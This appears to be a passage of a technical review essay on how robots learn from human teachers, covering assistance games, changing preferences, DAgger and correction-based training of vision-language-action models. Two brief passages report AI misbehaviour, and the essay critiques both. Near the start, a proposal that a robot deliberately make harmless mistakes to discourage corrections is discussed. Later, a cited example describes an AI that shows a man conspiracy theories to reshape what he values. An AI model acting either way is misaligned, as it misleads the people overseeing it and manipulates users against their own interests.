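The findings are a problem for robots that treat silence as approval. At the average rates in the table, about a quarter of the attempts people left alone would have been failures with the weaker robot, compared with about 1% with the stronger one. (Wang and colleagues rank the two robots in the opposite order on this measure, which is hard to reconcile with their other rates.) So silence seems least reliable when the robot has most to learn. The result also seems to conflict with MILE's formula, which, on the simplest reading, predicts that people will step in sooner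 if they expect a robot to do badly.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a competent robot could occasionally make harmless mistakes on purpose to discourage needless corrections. This seems likely to hurt learning more than help it. They say themselves that missed corrections do more damage than unnecessary ones, because an unnecessary correction still shows the robot an acceptable way to do the task.

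Since the robot never learned, the experiment does not meet condition A2. Someone teaching a robot that did learn might become stricter as they saw it improve. The robot would then have to work out whether it was getting worse or its teacher was expecting more.

### When teachers can't see the learning

Part of the inconsistency may come from the robots. Teachers adjust to what a pupil seems to have understood, but a robot's behaviour can mislead them about what it has learned. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) propose a scale for how closely a robot's learning is tied to the lesson. At the bottom are robots that don't learn from the lesson at all, followed by robots that update once after it, several times during it, or continuously. Many systems combine these.

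Dallas and colleagues applied the scale to 20 papers cited in the HIRL paper. They placed each system on the scale twice, once by when it actually learned and once by when its teacher would have thought it was learning.

In some studies, scripted gaze and responsive movements made the robot look attentive, although it learned nothing. People still exaggerated their actions and changed their timing to help it, but their effort could not affect its future behaviour.

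When robots learned only after the teaching had ended, their teachers couldn't see what the robots already knew, so they gave redundant demonstrations. In one experiment, collecting every demonstration before training took more time and mental effort than letting the robot learn and ask for examples along the way. None of the 20 papers described a robot that learned only by continuous updates.

This finding comes from a preliminary reading of the literature, not a new experiment. The systems also differ in more than when they update, so it is hard to say how much of the difference timing explains. The finding still matters for VLAs, which developers usually retrain in separate rounds. An owner who corrects such a robot on Monday may see the same mistake on Tuesday and conclude that teaching it is pointless, even if the correction will improve next month's model.

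### Robots that coach their teachers

Advocates of interactive learning can reply that teaching is a skill that robots can help people learn. One approach is machine teaching, in which software works out which examples would most help a particular learner and guides the person teaching it. *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) describes a trial that randomly assigned 32 people to a group that received scores for their demonstrations or to a control group. The guidance led novices to give better demonstrations.

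Later experiments suggest that the improvement carries over to other skills. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024), guidance improved teaching by 79% for the skills people had practised and 64% for others, and the benefit lasted. When a lesson went badly, most people in the control group changed only the direction of their inputs, while guided teachers learned to adjust the size as well. *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) found that guidance improved robot learning by 89% on the practised skill and 70% on new ones, with only eight demonstrations.

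Machine teaching normally requires the software to know the right answer in advance, but in a home, perhaps only the family knows what it wants. Because improvements in teaching carried over to other skills, owners could practise on a task with a known answer before teaching the robot their own habits. The experiments involved specific motor skills, though, and learning to demonstrate a movement well may not help someone teach a robot how to behave around guests.

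A robot can also guide its teacher without knowing how to do the task. Losey's inflatable bags show only where the robot is uncertain. In an experiment that Dallas and colleagues discuss, a robot moved to a new starting position between demonstrations. People who taught this robot valued varied examples more than people whose robot stayed still, and their robot learned better. By contrast, Gombolay cites evidence that people can get worse at teaching when they must diagnose a robot's problems only by watching it try.

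Inconsistent teaching is a serious objection to robots that take every correction or silence at face value, but a weaker objection to having people teach robots at all, because people teach better when they get useful feedback.

Coaching also fits poorly with HIRL's division of roles. As Baraka and colleagues define HIRL, the person is mainly the teacher and the robot mainly the learner. They see this as a step towards teams in which people and robots teach each other, and leave mutual learning to future work. Yet they describe one system, CoWriter, in which a child practises handwriting by correcting a robot that exaggerates the child's mistakes. The child's handwriting improves, but condition A2 concerns only whether the robot improves.

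## The case for treating person and robot as two adapting agents

When a robot coaches its owner, the owner's behaviour changes, which in turn changes what the robot learns from them. In *Redefining Robot Generalization Through Interactive Intelligence*, Dey (2025) argues that developers should design for this mutual learning now, and that robot foundation models must represent the robot and its human partner as two adapting agents.

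She calls existing models "single-agent" because they take an instruction and then act as if nobody else were making decisions. Her main examples, both from 2022, are Gato, which plays video games and controls a robot arm, and RT-1, which picks up and moves objects. If someone asks Gato to hand over a block it is about to put down, it can't respond without a reset or retraining. RT-1 takes a single instruction at the start, so it can't ask a person what an ambiguous request means or agree on a new goal halfway through.

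Dey has two other complaints about these models. They treat the robot as the only one that adapts, although a person who works with it gets tired, shifts posture and learns how it behaves over time. They also keep no lasting record of what a particular person likes, such as a light grip on fragile objects or an arm that doesn't approach from the left.

### Why start with prostheses and exoskeletons?

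Dey builds her argument around wearable robots. A powered leg moves with its wearer at every step, so the wearer can't walk away from it as they could from a household robot. The wearer's muscles and the leg's motor act on the same body, so each has to respond to the other, and a small delay or mismatch can cause a fall.

Many of today's robotic legs use a finite-state machine, which is a list of modes such as standing, walking and climbing stairs, with rules for switching between them when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. This is easy to build and understand, but the leg switches only after the wearer has begun to move differently, and the thresholds are much the same for everyone.

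Other researchers had already described a prosthesis as a partner, in papers such as *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (2017) and *Joint Action is a Framework for Understanding Partnerships* (2022). Dey's contribution is to call for the same relationship with large pretrained models and propose a four-module architecture.

### One step of a powered leg

Suppose a woman with a powered prosthesis below the knee walks off a pavement onto a grassy slope.

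In the sensing module, electrodes pick up the electrical activity of her remaining leg muscles (electromyography, or EMG), motion sensors track the leg, and a camera records the grass. Language and multimodal models combine these signals with anything she has said about comfort or speed to propose changes to the leg's settings, such as making the ankle a fifth softer.

A teamwork model then checks the proposal against what it has inferred about her. Dey takes this model from research on ad hoc teamwork, which studies agents that must cooperate with partners they have never practised with. The model can't observe the woman's intentions, so it estimates them, along with her fatigue and comfort limits, from her muscles, gait and words. If she seems tired, it might keep more of the support. After the step, it compares what she did with what it predicted and corrects its estimates.

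The third module predicts what will happen next in her body and on the ground, so that the ankle can adjust before her foot lands. Dey models it on a neuroscience theory that the brain predicts the sensory results of its own commands instead of waiting for feedback.

The motor now needs a torque. Dey describes her modules in words and leaves the final controller open, but a common design makes the joint behave like a damped spring:

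$$\tau = k\,(q_0 - q) - b\,\dot q.$$

Here $q$ is the ankle's angle, $q_0$ its resting angle, $\dot q$ its speed, $k$ its stiffness and $b$ its damping. If the stiffness is 5 newton-metres per degree and the ankle is momentarily still at 8 degrees from its resting angle, the motor pushes back with 40 newton-metres. At the softer setting of 4, it pushes back with 32. A "reflex" layer beneath the other modules blocks any unsafe outputs they produce.

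The memory module stores the setting together with the circumstances, so the leg can start from that setting the next time she walks on grass. The leg can also ask her whether the stiffness is comfortable, or check for signs of discomfort, and adjust.

Dey still wants developers to pretrain the system on recordings of many wearers, labeled for comfort and terrain, before it adapts to one person. That adaptation takes some human effort for every device, which advocates of training first want to avoid, but wearers provide much of the data just by walking.

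Speed may be a bigger obstacle. A walking step takes roughly half a second, which leaves little time for a large language model to compute a response. The slower modules would probably have to set the stiffness in advance, while a fast controller produces the torque. Dey gives no update rates, so it is unclear how much of the architecture could run within a single step.

### A game in which only the person knows the goal

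An assistance game is a mathematical version of the same relationship. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a game between a person $H$ and a robot $R$, with these parts:

- a set $\mathcal S$ of states of the world, such as the terrain and the position of the leg;
- a set of actions for each player, $\mathcal A^H$ and $\mathcal A^R$;
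- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, which gives the probability of the next state;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible preferences $\theta$, and a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that both players receive;
- a starting distribution $P_0(s, \theta)$, which both players know;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Only the person observes $\theta$. Both players try to maximise the same quantity,

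$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

The robot therefore receives the same reward as the person without knowing what that reward is. This gives the robot a reason to learn about the person and the person a reason to teach it. The robot should learn to satisfy the person's desires without adopting them as its own. For example, if it watches someone's morning routine, it should learn to make them coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

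A person's preferences can concern how the robot does a task as well as what it does. *Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated assistive tasks, scores the robot partly on the simulated person's preferences for force, speed and number of contacts. It gives these preferences to both agents, whereas in an assistance game the robot would have to work them out.

It does so by watching what the person does. If $b_t(\theta)$ is the probability that the robot assigns to each possible preference, then after seeing the action $a^H_t$ it updates to

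$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; b_t(\theta).$$

That probability can be wrong if we fill it in the obvious way, by assuming that people do whatever is best for them at the moment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why with a small example. A person and a robot make paperclips, worth $\theta$ each, and staples, worth $1-\theta$ each. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

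Let $\theta = 0.49$, so that the person slightly prefers staples. On her own turn, two staples would earn her 1.02 and one of each only 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot concludes that she wants staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She does better to give up 0.02 now and gain 4.1 later, so a robot that expects short-sighted behaviour would fail to predict her best action. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot estimated those preferences better from demonstrations selected for teaching than from demonstrations that simply did the task well.

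One of their theorems complicates Dey's position. They prove that any such game can be rewritten as a planning problem with a single decision-maker, in which $\theta$ is a hidden part of the state. So a model with one agent can still account for the person, as long as it represents her preferences.

That single decision-maker, however, chooses a strategy for the person as well as for the robot. The theorem describes how well the two could do if they agreed in advance on what every action would mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person this way and leave coordination to later work. Ad hoc teamwork is useful here because it generally treats the partner's behaviour as the unknown and the goal as shared, whereas an assistance game treats the goal as the unknown. The maker of a prosthetic leg usually faces both problems, because it knows neither what a new wearer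 wants nor how she will show it.

### A softer ankle, then a firmer one

In the original definition, the preference $\theta$ is static, so the definition can't represent a wearer who changes her mind. The simplest fix is to let $\theta$ vary over time and add a rule for how it changes, $P(\theta_{t+1} \mid \theta_t)$.

Suppose the wearer wants either a softer or a firmer ankle, and the leg starts with even odds on each. Every few minutes it detects a signal, such as a remark or the way she tenses her muscles. Each signal points to either "soft" or "firm" and matches what she wants 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each soft signal multiplies the odds that she wants a softer ankle by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and each firm signal divides them by 4.

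The first six signals are all soft. Then her leg grows stronger, she starts to want a firmer ankle, and every later signal is firm.

A fixed estimate uses all the evidence equally. An estimate that allows for change assumes a 5% chance that her preference has flipped since the last signal. If $p$ is the probability that she wants a softer ankle, then before each new signal the leg replaces it with

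$$p' = 0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1-p).$$

| Signals so far | Probability of "softer", fixed estimate | Probability of "softer", allowing for change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 soft | 80% | 80% |
| 6 soft | 99.98% | 98.3% |
| 6 soft, then 1 firm | 99.9% | 78% |
| 6 soft, then 2 firm | 99.6% | 43% |
| 6 soft, then 3 firm | 98.5% | 16% |
| 6 soft, then 7 firm | 20% | 2% |

The estimate that allows for change switches to the wearer's new preference after two firm signals, while the fixed one needs seven. The fixed estimate would also get slower the longer she used the leg, since it takes about as long to unlearn a preference as the preference lasted. If a wearer had been content with a soft ankle for a year, the leg might take another year to adjust.

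Allowing for change makes the leg more likely to switch by mistake. If the wearer still wants a soft ankle, any two signals in a row have a 4% chance of both pointing to "firm" by accident, which could be enough to switch it. If the designer lowers the assumed chance of a flip from 5% to 1%, the switch takes three firm signals, and any given three have a 0.8% chance of all pointing to "firm" by accident. The right setting depends on how often people change their minds, and the leg has no data on that for a new wearer.

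A person's preference can seem to change over time when it actually depends on where she is. If she wants a softer ankle only on grass, the fixed estimate mixes the two surfaces together. The estimate that discounts old evidence has to relearn her preference every time she crosses a lawn, which makes her uncomfortable for a few signals. Keeping a separate estimate for each surface solves both problems, which is a good argument for the memory module.

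### Changes that the device helps to cause

So far the wearer's preference has changed for reasons unrelated to the leg, and her signals have kept the same meaning. When she and the leg both adapt, the leg may change what she prefers, and the meaning of her signals may change too.

Her habits can change while her preference stays the same. Suppose she still wants a softer ankle but gets used to the firm one and stops tensing against it, so that only 20% of her signals point to "soft". The leg will then assign a high probability to her preferring it firm. Allowing for changes in $\theta$ doesn't help, because $\theta$ hasn't changed. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a study of assistance games, explains that the robot's update depends on the person's whole policy, which determines how likely each action is under each preference. So the leg has to estimate both what she wants and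 how her actions express it. Passive signals may not be enough to separate the two, and asking her directly, as Dey suggests, may be the easiest way to find out.

Designers also have to decide whether a robot should treat people's actions as attempts to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot does better if it mistakenly takes a teacher's actions at face value than if it mistakenly looks for a lesson in the actions of someone who isn't teaching. This suggests that a robot should take its wearer's signals at face value when the wearer is just walking home.

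A harder problem appears if the leg can influence her preference. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by putting the preference into the transition rule along with the state of the world:

$$\mathcal T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Because the machine's action $a_t$ now affects $\theta_{t+1}$, the machine can raise its score by changing the person. In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man who doesn't want them. This loses 100 points the first time, but makes him value them at 100 points from then on. A system that counts his satisfaction at each moment will show them to him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

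A leg could do something similar by keeping the ankle firm until its wearer stopped minding. That might be manipulation or what her physiotherapist would recommend, and the mathematics doesn't determine which. Designers have to choose whether her earlier or her later preference counts. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing and found that each either rewarded undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be useful.

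Recent theory can handle changing preferences if the assistant doesn't affect them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the person's preference may differ every round. The person sees the preference and acts, and the assistant sees only the action and responds. In effect, the two have to develop a code in which particular actions stand for particular preferences. The paper gives learning rules for both players under which the average reward catches up with at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed code would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

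The guarantee requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if the preferences can respond to earlier rounds, which is the situation Dey cares about. In their solution, the person rarely changes strategy and the assistant adapts quickly to follow. This suggests that two partners who both change all the time may be harder to coordinate than a steady person and a responsive machine, though it doesn't show that mutual adaptation is bad.

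The person may also have things to learn about the task. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reverses the usual assumption by having the robot know the rewards and the person discover them over repeated rounds. Both cases apply to someone with a new prosthetic leg, who knows what feels comfortable but may not know what the leg can do.

### How much of the complaint still holds?

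Dey expects interactive models to be safer and more robust than single-agent ones, but her paper reports no experiment. She doesn't build the four modules or compare them with a finite-state machine. The parallels with the brain are a reasonable source of ideas but aren't evidence that the design works. Direct evidence from wearers can be hard to find even in research on co-adaptation. For example, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) lists a prosthetic-leg study that was a simulation with no human participants.

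Her examples were also more than two years old when she published. Researchers had been working on spoken corrections during a task since at least 2022, as the references in *RT-H* (2024) show. In the same month as Dey's paper, *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) presented a two-level system that takes corrections at any point. A vision-language model uses the camera images and the user's words to choose a short command, which a VLA carries out. The vision-language model runs again every second, or immediately if the user speaks. The user can tell the robot to leave a dish alone, point out that an object isn't rubbish, or change the task completely, and the robot can reply with a confirmation or a clarification.

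This addresses most of the complaint about mid-task corrections and part of the one about turn-taking. Kadam and Parsa now recommend a two-level design to developers who need live corrections. But the conversation is still rather one-sided. Shi and colleagues trained the upper level by having a vision-language model generate requests and interruptions to fit recordings of the robot, so the robot learned from imagined users. Once the robot has dealt with an interruption, the user can signal that it may resume the original task.

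Dey's points about co-adaptation and lasting preferences hold up better. Hi Robot chooses its commands from the current images and the prompt, neither of which contains an estimate of how the user's habits are changing.

More recent VLAs do have memories, but they mostly use them to keep track of the task rather than what someone likes. For example, in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot that sorts packages keeps written notes on its progress, and the notes start empty at each deployment. *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a "long-term" store of internal records of the robot's actions, which the robot uses to tell how far it has got.

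The missing part may not be hard to add. *MEM* (2026) combines a short visual memory with a longer one in language, which could easily hold a sentence such as "she likes a softer ankle on grass." Deciding what to keep is harder. Kadam and Parsa advise developers to add history only when the task needs it, because long histories slow the robot down and can lead it to rely on cues unrelated to the right action. For example, if its owner asked for help on three rainy days, a robot might learn to help only when it rains.

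### From a leg to a living room

Dey says the same logic extends to factories, disaster response and smart homes, but she supports this mainly with examples. A robot that tidies a room is not attached to anyone, and its owner may be at work while it picks up the toys. If the owner is at home, she can tell the robot what she wants, so measuring her muscle activity would add little.

Even for wearable devices, some researchers are trying to reduce the wearer's role. *Towards Biosignals-Free Autonomous Prosthetic Hand Control via Imitation Learning* (2025) aims for a hand that works without signals from the wearer's body. Wearing a robot therefore doesn't determine how much wearer and robot must adapt to each other, although a hand that grasps a cup is easier to make autonomous than a leg that has to keep someone upright.

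Preferences about how to do a job carry over. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) cites studies in which robots made assembly work more efficient by adapting to their users' preferences, even though the goal was the same for everyone. The methods can carry over too. Bıyık's *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) used both home robots and lower-body exoskeletons to test ways of learning from people's comparisons. It also included a method for rewards that change over time.

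People also change their goals partway through household tasks. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2025) studies a robot that helps someone cook any of 30 recipes without being told which. The robot compares the person's actions with known plans. If someone who seemed to be making a salad picks up chocolate, and no plan fits what they have done so far, the robot infers that the goal has changed. It then looks for earlier actions that could still be useful, starting with the most general ones. Chopped vegetables suit a stew as well as a salad, so they remain evidence about the new goal. This improves on the ankle example, where the leg could only discount all its old evidence at the same rate.

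The cooking robot found the new goal quickly and finished sooner than robots using three other methods, including one that updated its beliefs passively from recent actions. The setting was simple, since the robot knew every possible goal and the two partners took turns. But the result shows that a robot can benefit from modelling a changeable person even when the two don't touch.

A household robot gets evidence about people's preferences much less often than a leg does. A leg that gets a signal every ten minutes could register a new preference within half an hour. A robot that tidies once a day, and hears one comment each time, would take two or three days to do the same with signals of the same quality. Waiting for patterns in people's behaviour is a poor strategy at that rate, so the household robot has more reason to ask what people want and to remember the answer.

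It also has more people to tell apart. Dey's leg has one wearer, and an assistance game in its basic form has one person with one $\theta$. In a family, one parent may want the toys in the basket and the other on the shelf. If the robot can't tell the parents apart, it will treat them as one person who keeps changing their mind, and an estimate of $\theta$ that allows for change will shift toward the preference of whoever spoke last.

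## Whether pretrained robots still need correction by people

A household robot that has learned where each parent wants the toys can still drop them on the way. Even after training on a huge collection of human video, Helix 2.5 failed at nearly half its chores in unfamiliar homes. Developers can respond to such failures by recording more people doing the job properly, or by letting the robot try and having someone correct it when it goes wrong. The argument for correction predates robot foundation models and starts with a calculation of how mistakes add up.

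### How small errors compound

A policy trained by behavioural cloning learns only from situations its demonstrators encountered. Suppose a robot carrying a cup drifts a centimetre to the left. If no demonstrator drifted there, the robot has no example of how to get back, so its next movement is more likely to be wrong too and take it even further from its training data.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give limits on the damage. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the policy acts differently from the expert in a situation the expert would reach. For a policy trained on fixed demonstrations,

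$$\text{extra cost} \le \varepsilon T^2.$$

Their alternative is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The robot acts, an expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the developers add those labels to the training data and train again. After enough rounds, and leaving aside a constant,

$$\text{extra cost} \le u\,\varepsilon T.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations the robot itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on.

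With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $T = 100$ and $u = 1$, the limit is 100 for cloning and 1 for DAgger. The cost of a 100-step task can never exceed 100, so the limit for cloning is uninformative in this case.

These are worst cases, but a simple example shows where the gap comes from. A robot with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. Over those 100 steps, it averages 37 bad steps if it never recovers from its first mistake, but only one if it recovers from each mistake immediately.

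DAgger's advantage therefore depends on $u$, which is small for a mistake like misplacing a sock, because an expert could pick it up again. A smashed glass can't be repaired, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's error bound is then no better than cloning's. In this theory, correction is most useful for mistakes that an expert could still fix.

DAgger is also a lot of work for the expert, who has to label every situation. Roboticists often use a variant called HG-DAgger, in which a person watches the robot and takes over only when it seems about to fail.

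### When recordings might be enough

For years, many researchers took the gap between $T^2$ and $T$ as a reason to prefer interactive teaching. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the gap is smaller than it looks. They assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that one of the policies the learner can choose from matches the expert exactly, and that training maximises the probability the policy gives to the recorded actions. Then, ignoring constants,

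$$\text{lost reward} \lesssim \frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $R$ is the largest total reward available in one attempt.

The task's length doesn't affect this formula except through $R$. If the only reward is one point for finishing, $R$ is 1 however long the task takes. If the robot can earn a point at every step, $R$ equals $T$, so the loss grows with $T$ rather than $T^2$. Length has no further effect because training on whole recordings limits the chance that the robot departs from the expert anywhere in the task. A longer task offers more chances to depart, but each recording also contains more steps to learn from.

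Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, access to an expert during training can't improve on this guarantee in the worst case. Expert help can still be useful, but an argument for it has to be based on something specific to the problem, such as how easily an expert can recover from the robot's mistakes.

These assumptions hold less well for robots. Two operators rarely move a robot's arm in the same way, and an operator may see things that the robot's cameras miss. More importantly, a robot's movements are continuous, so a copied joint angle will always be slightly off, whereas a program that chooses between "left" and "right" can match an expert exactly.

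*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from an expert's data can make larger errors in use than in training, by a factor that grows exponentially with the task's length. This can happen even when the expert acts smoothly and predictably and the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out quickly by themselves.

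Intuitively, an expert who stays on a narrow path reveals little about how to respond to small departures from it. The learner has to extrapolate, and its response may make a departure bigger. If each step multiplies the departure by 1.1, 0.1 mm becomes 12 mm after 50 steps and 1.4 m after 100.

This theorem doesn't cover policies whose actions are jumpy, depend on more than the current situation, or have a randomness that varies sharply from one situation to another. It also doesn't apply if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Simchowitz and colleagues use these exceptions to explain why some popular designs in robotics work well. A VLA like π0 samples a chunk of movements at random and commits to it, so the theorem doesn't show that it must fail.

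Chunks also reduce the number of decisions in a task. At 30 commands a second, a one-minute job takes 1,800 commands but only 36 chunks of 50. But the robot can't react to anything new until it computes another chunk.

The theory suggests that pretrained robots need examples of recovering from mistakes. These could come from a person who takes over, from imperfect demonstrations, or from another source, so the theory doesn't establish whether the robots need correction by people.

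### Do corrections help in practice?

The best-known attempt to train a VLA with corrections is RECAP, the training method behind π*0.6. Amin and colleagues report that on some of the hardest tasks it more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. But RECAP trains on both experts' takeovers and the robot's own practice, so it is unclear from these results how much of the improvement came from people.

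*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. It fine-tuned a separate copy of π0.5 for each of four tasks, using 200 to 900 demonstrations. Each training method then got the same amount of robot time, 90 attempts on each of the three real tasks and 45 on the simulated one. For the two methods that could use human corrections, about 20 of the attempts were corrections recorded in advance, and an operator with virtual-reality controls watched the rest and took over when the robot was about to fail.

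The success rates come from 60 trials per task, during which nobody intervened.

| Method | Uses corrections? | Charging a phone | Hanging up a snack | Aligning a cloth | Placing a bowl (simulated) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting VLA | No | 90% | 0% | 37% | 28% | 38.8% |
| DSRL | No | 93% | 13% | 32% | 30% | 42.1% |
| RLT | Yes | 58% | 22% | 73% | 77% | 57.5% |
| BEE | Yes | 100% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 91.2% |

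The averages slightly overstate how well the robots do. For the phone and the cloth, the score covers only the delicate last phase, such as lining up the charger and plugging it in, and leaves out earlier failures.

DSRL, in which the robot practises alone, gained only about three percentage points over the starting VLA. Both methods with human help gained much more. This is decent evidence that corrections are valuable when robot time is scarce. However, the methods also differ in other ways, so a better algorithm for practising alone might close some of the gap.

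RLT and BEE both use human corrections, but in different ways. When a person takes over, RLT replaces the VLA's proposed movement in its records with the person's correction. The part of the system that learns to refine proposals therefore receives some human movements as input during training, but only the VLA's proposals afterward. RLT still reached 97% on phone charging with roughly three times as much robot data.

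BEE keeps both the proposal and the correction, and trains a small network to predict how a person would change any given proposal. For each joint $j$, the network predicts a corrected value $\hat a_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$, which is large if people's corrections to that joint vary a lot. The robot then looks for the movement most likely to succeed while keeping

$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{(a_j - \hat a_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

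below a fixed limit. ($D$ is the number of values in the chunk.)

In the phone task, the spread of people's corrections was about three times as large on the most variable joint as on the most consistent one. A departure of the same size from the correction therefore counts about nine times as much on the most consistent joint. The robot follows people closely on joints where their corrections are consistent and experiments on the others.

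The operator helped substantially, controlling the robot for 12% of the training time on the phone task, 17% on the snack task and 65% on the cloth task. But each task took at most an hour and a half of robot time, because training was limited to 90 attempts of up to a minute each.

### Copying a correction can make the robot worse

DAgger trains a policy to copy an operator's corrections, on the assumption that they contain the right action. When Zhao and colleagues tried this on phone charging, imitating the operator lowered the starting VLA's success rate from 90% to 63%, even though DAgger got 20 more live attempts than BEE.

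*ROVE* (2026), which studies a humanoid robot made by XPENG, describes a similar failure and suggests a cause. The robot had to wipe marks off a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. Taking over a humanoid is much harder than nudging a robot arm. One person supervises and pauses the robot when it seems about to fail. A second person, wearing a virtual-reality headset, matches their body and hands to the robot's pose and then takes control. The match is never perfect, and the operator can't feel what the robot is touching. Even highly skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back before they make any progress.

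A robot trained to copy everything a person does while taking over control also learns the person's hesitation. In tests on two tasks, HG-DAgger, which trains on these takeovers, produced a policy that did worse than one trained only on demonstrations, and the robot often moved hesitantly.

ROVE divides each episode into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adjustment, and the recovery. Its reward function subtracts one point for every step and 500 points for a failure. It also subtracts 500 points at the end of the adjustment, so that the robot doesn't learn to value the failing attempt or the fumbling that followed it.

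Like RECAP, ROVE then trains a value function. Because the recordings mix good recoveries with bad ones, its estimates of how a situation will turn out lean towards the good ones. If $d$ is the difference between an observed outcome and the current estimate, training minimises

$$w\,d^2, \qquad w = \tau \text{ if } d > 0, \quad w = 1-\tau \text{ if } d < 0.$$

For example, if half the recordings from a situation lead to a score of −100 and half to −500, their average is −300. With $\tau = 0.9$, the estimate is −140, which is closer to what a good recovery achieves. The robot's policy then learns to prefer movements that score well on this scale, whether a person or the robot made them.

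Over three rounds of attempts and takeovers, successes rose from 9 to 16 out of 20 on the whiteboard and from 17 to 26 out of 30 with the toaster. The samples are small, but performance improved on both tasks. More demonstrations also improved the robot, but robots trained on demonstrations alone rarely recovered from mistakes, for example by going back over a mark they had missed.

Human help can mislead a robot in another way, by making a bad situation look safe. Suppose a robot often misaligns a phone case, and an operator rescues it eight times out of ten. The records show that a misaligned case usually ends in success, although the robot might manage it only twice in ten tries by itself. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ALOE*, deal with this by estimating what would happen if the current policy carried on:

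$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi_{\text{current}}.$$

The value $Q$ of an action is its immediate reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the next situation $s'$, assuming the robot, not the operator, chooses the next action $a'$. ALOE's full version applies this calculation to whole chunks of movement and uses the lowest of several estimates of $Q$. It folded laundry successfully 59% of the time, compared with 45% for a version that judged situations by how past episodes turned out.

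The failures of DAgger are consistent with the theory of Ross and colleagues. Their limit on the policy's error depends on how well the policy can fit the expert's labels, and it assumes that the expert's behaviour is worth copying. When a person takes over hesitantly, their actions are harder to fit and less worth copying. People are inconsistent teachers even when they only have to push a robot's arm, and controlling a humanoid's whole body is much harder.

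### Teaching the reason for a correction

Copying can also fail when the setup changes. If a person steers a mug around a coffee machine's steam handle, the recorded path is right only for that mug, machine and starting position. Learning to keep away from the handle would transfer to other setups.

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, try to capture that lesson. When a person takes over, they also say what they are correcting, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model turns the explanation and the recorded movements into a short program that assigns a cost to any arrangement of the objects:

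$$C = C_{\text{gate}}\,\big(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\, C_{\text{task}}\big).$$

The gate is 1 when the correction is relevant and 0 otherwise. In the steam handle example, the correction term might rise as the mug gets closer to the handle, while the task term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the robot moving towards its goal. The software uses the recording to check that the program scores the moments before the takeover worse than the person's movements, and that it raises an alarm before the person steps in. If either check fails, the vision-language model revises the program.

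When the robot next gets into similar trouble, its VLA proposes several movements, the software predicts where each would put the objects, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest cost. The VLA's weights never change, but the robot keeps the program, so it has still learned something if the test is to run the task again without the person.

In simulation, Bahety and colleagues gave five to eight corrections per task. A vision-language-action model (VLA) fine-tuned to copy the corrections improved when it started from the same positions, but not from new ones. The programs worked from new positions and in unseen kitchens. On one coffee-mug task, the programs reached 84% success after eight corrections, while the fine-tuned VLA reached 28%.

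On a real robot arm, with three to six corrections for each of three tasks, the method completed an average of 61.0% of the stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. These figures include partial progress, so the share of tasks the robot finished could be much lower. But when the objects had moved and the scene was otherwise the same, the method's result was statistically indistinguishable from the uncorrected VLA's.

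To test how widely a single correction applies, the researchers also took the program learned from one takeover near the steam handle and deliberately drove the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes. The robot avoided the collision every time. Ten successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, but the result is striking for a single correction.

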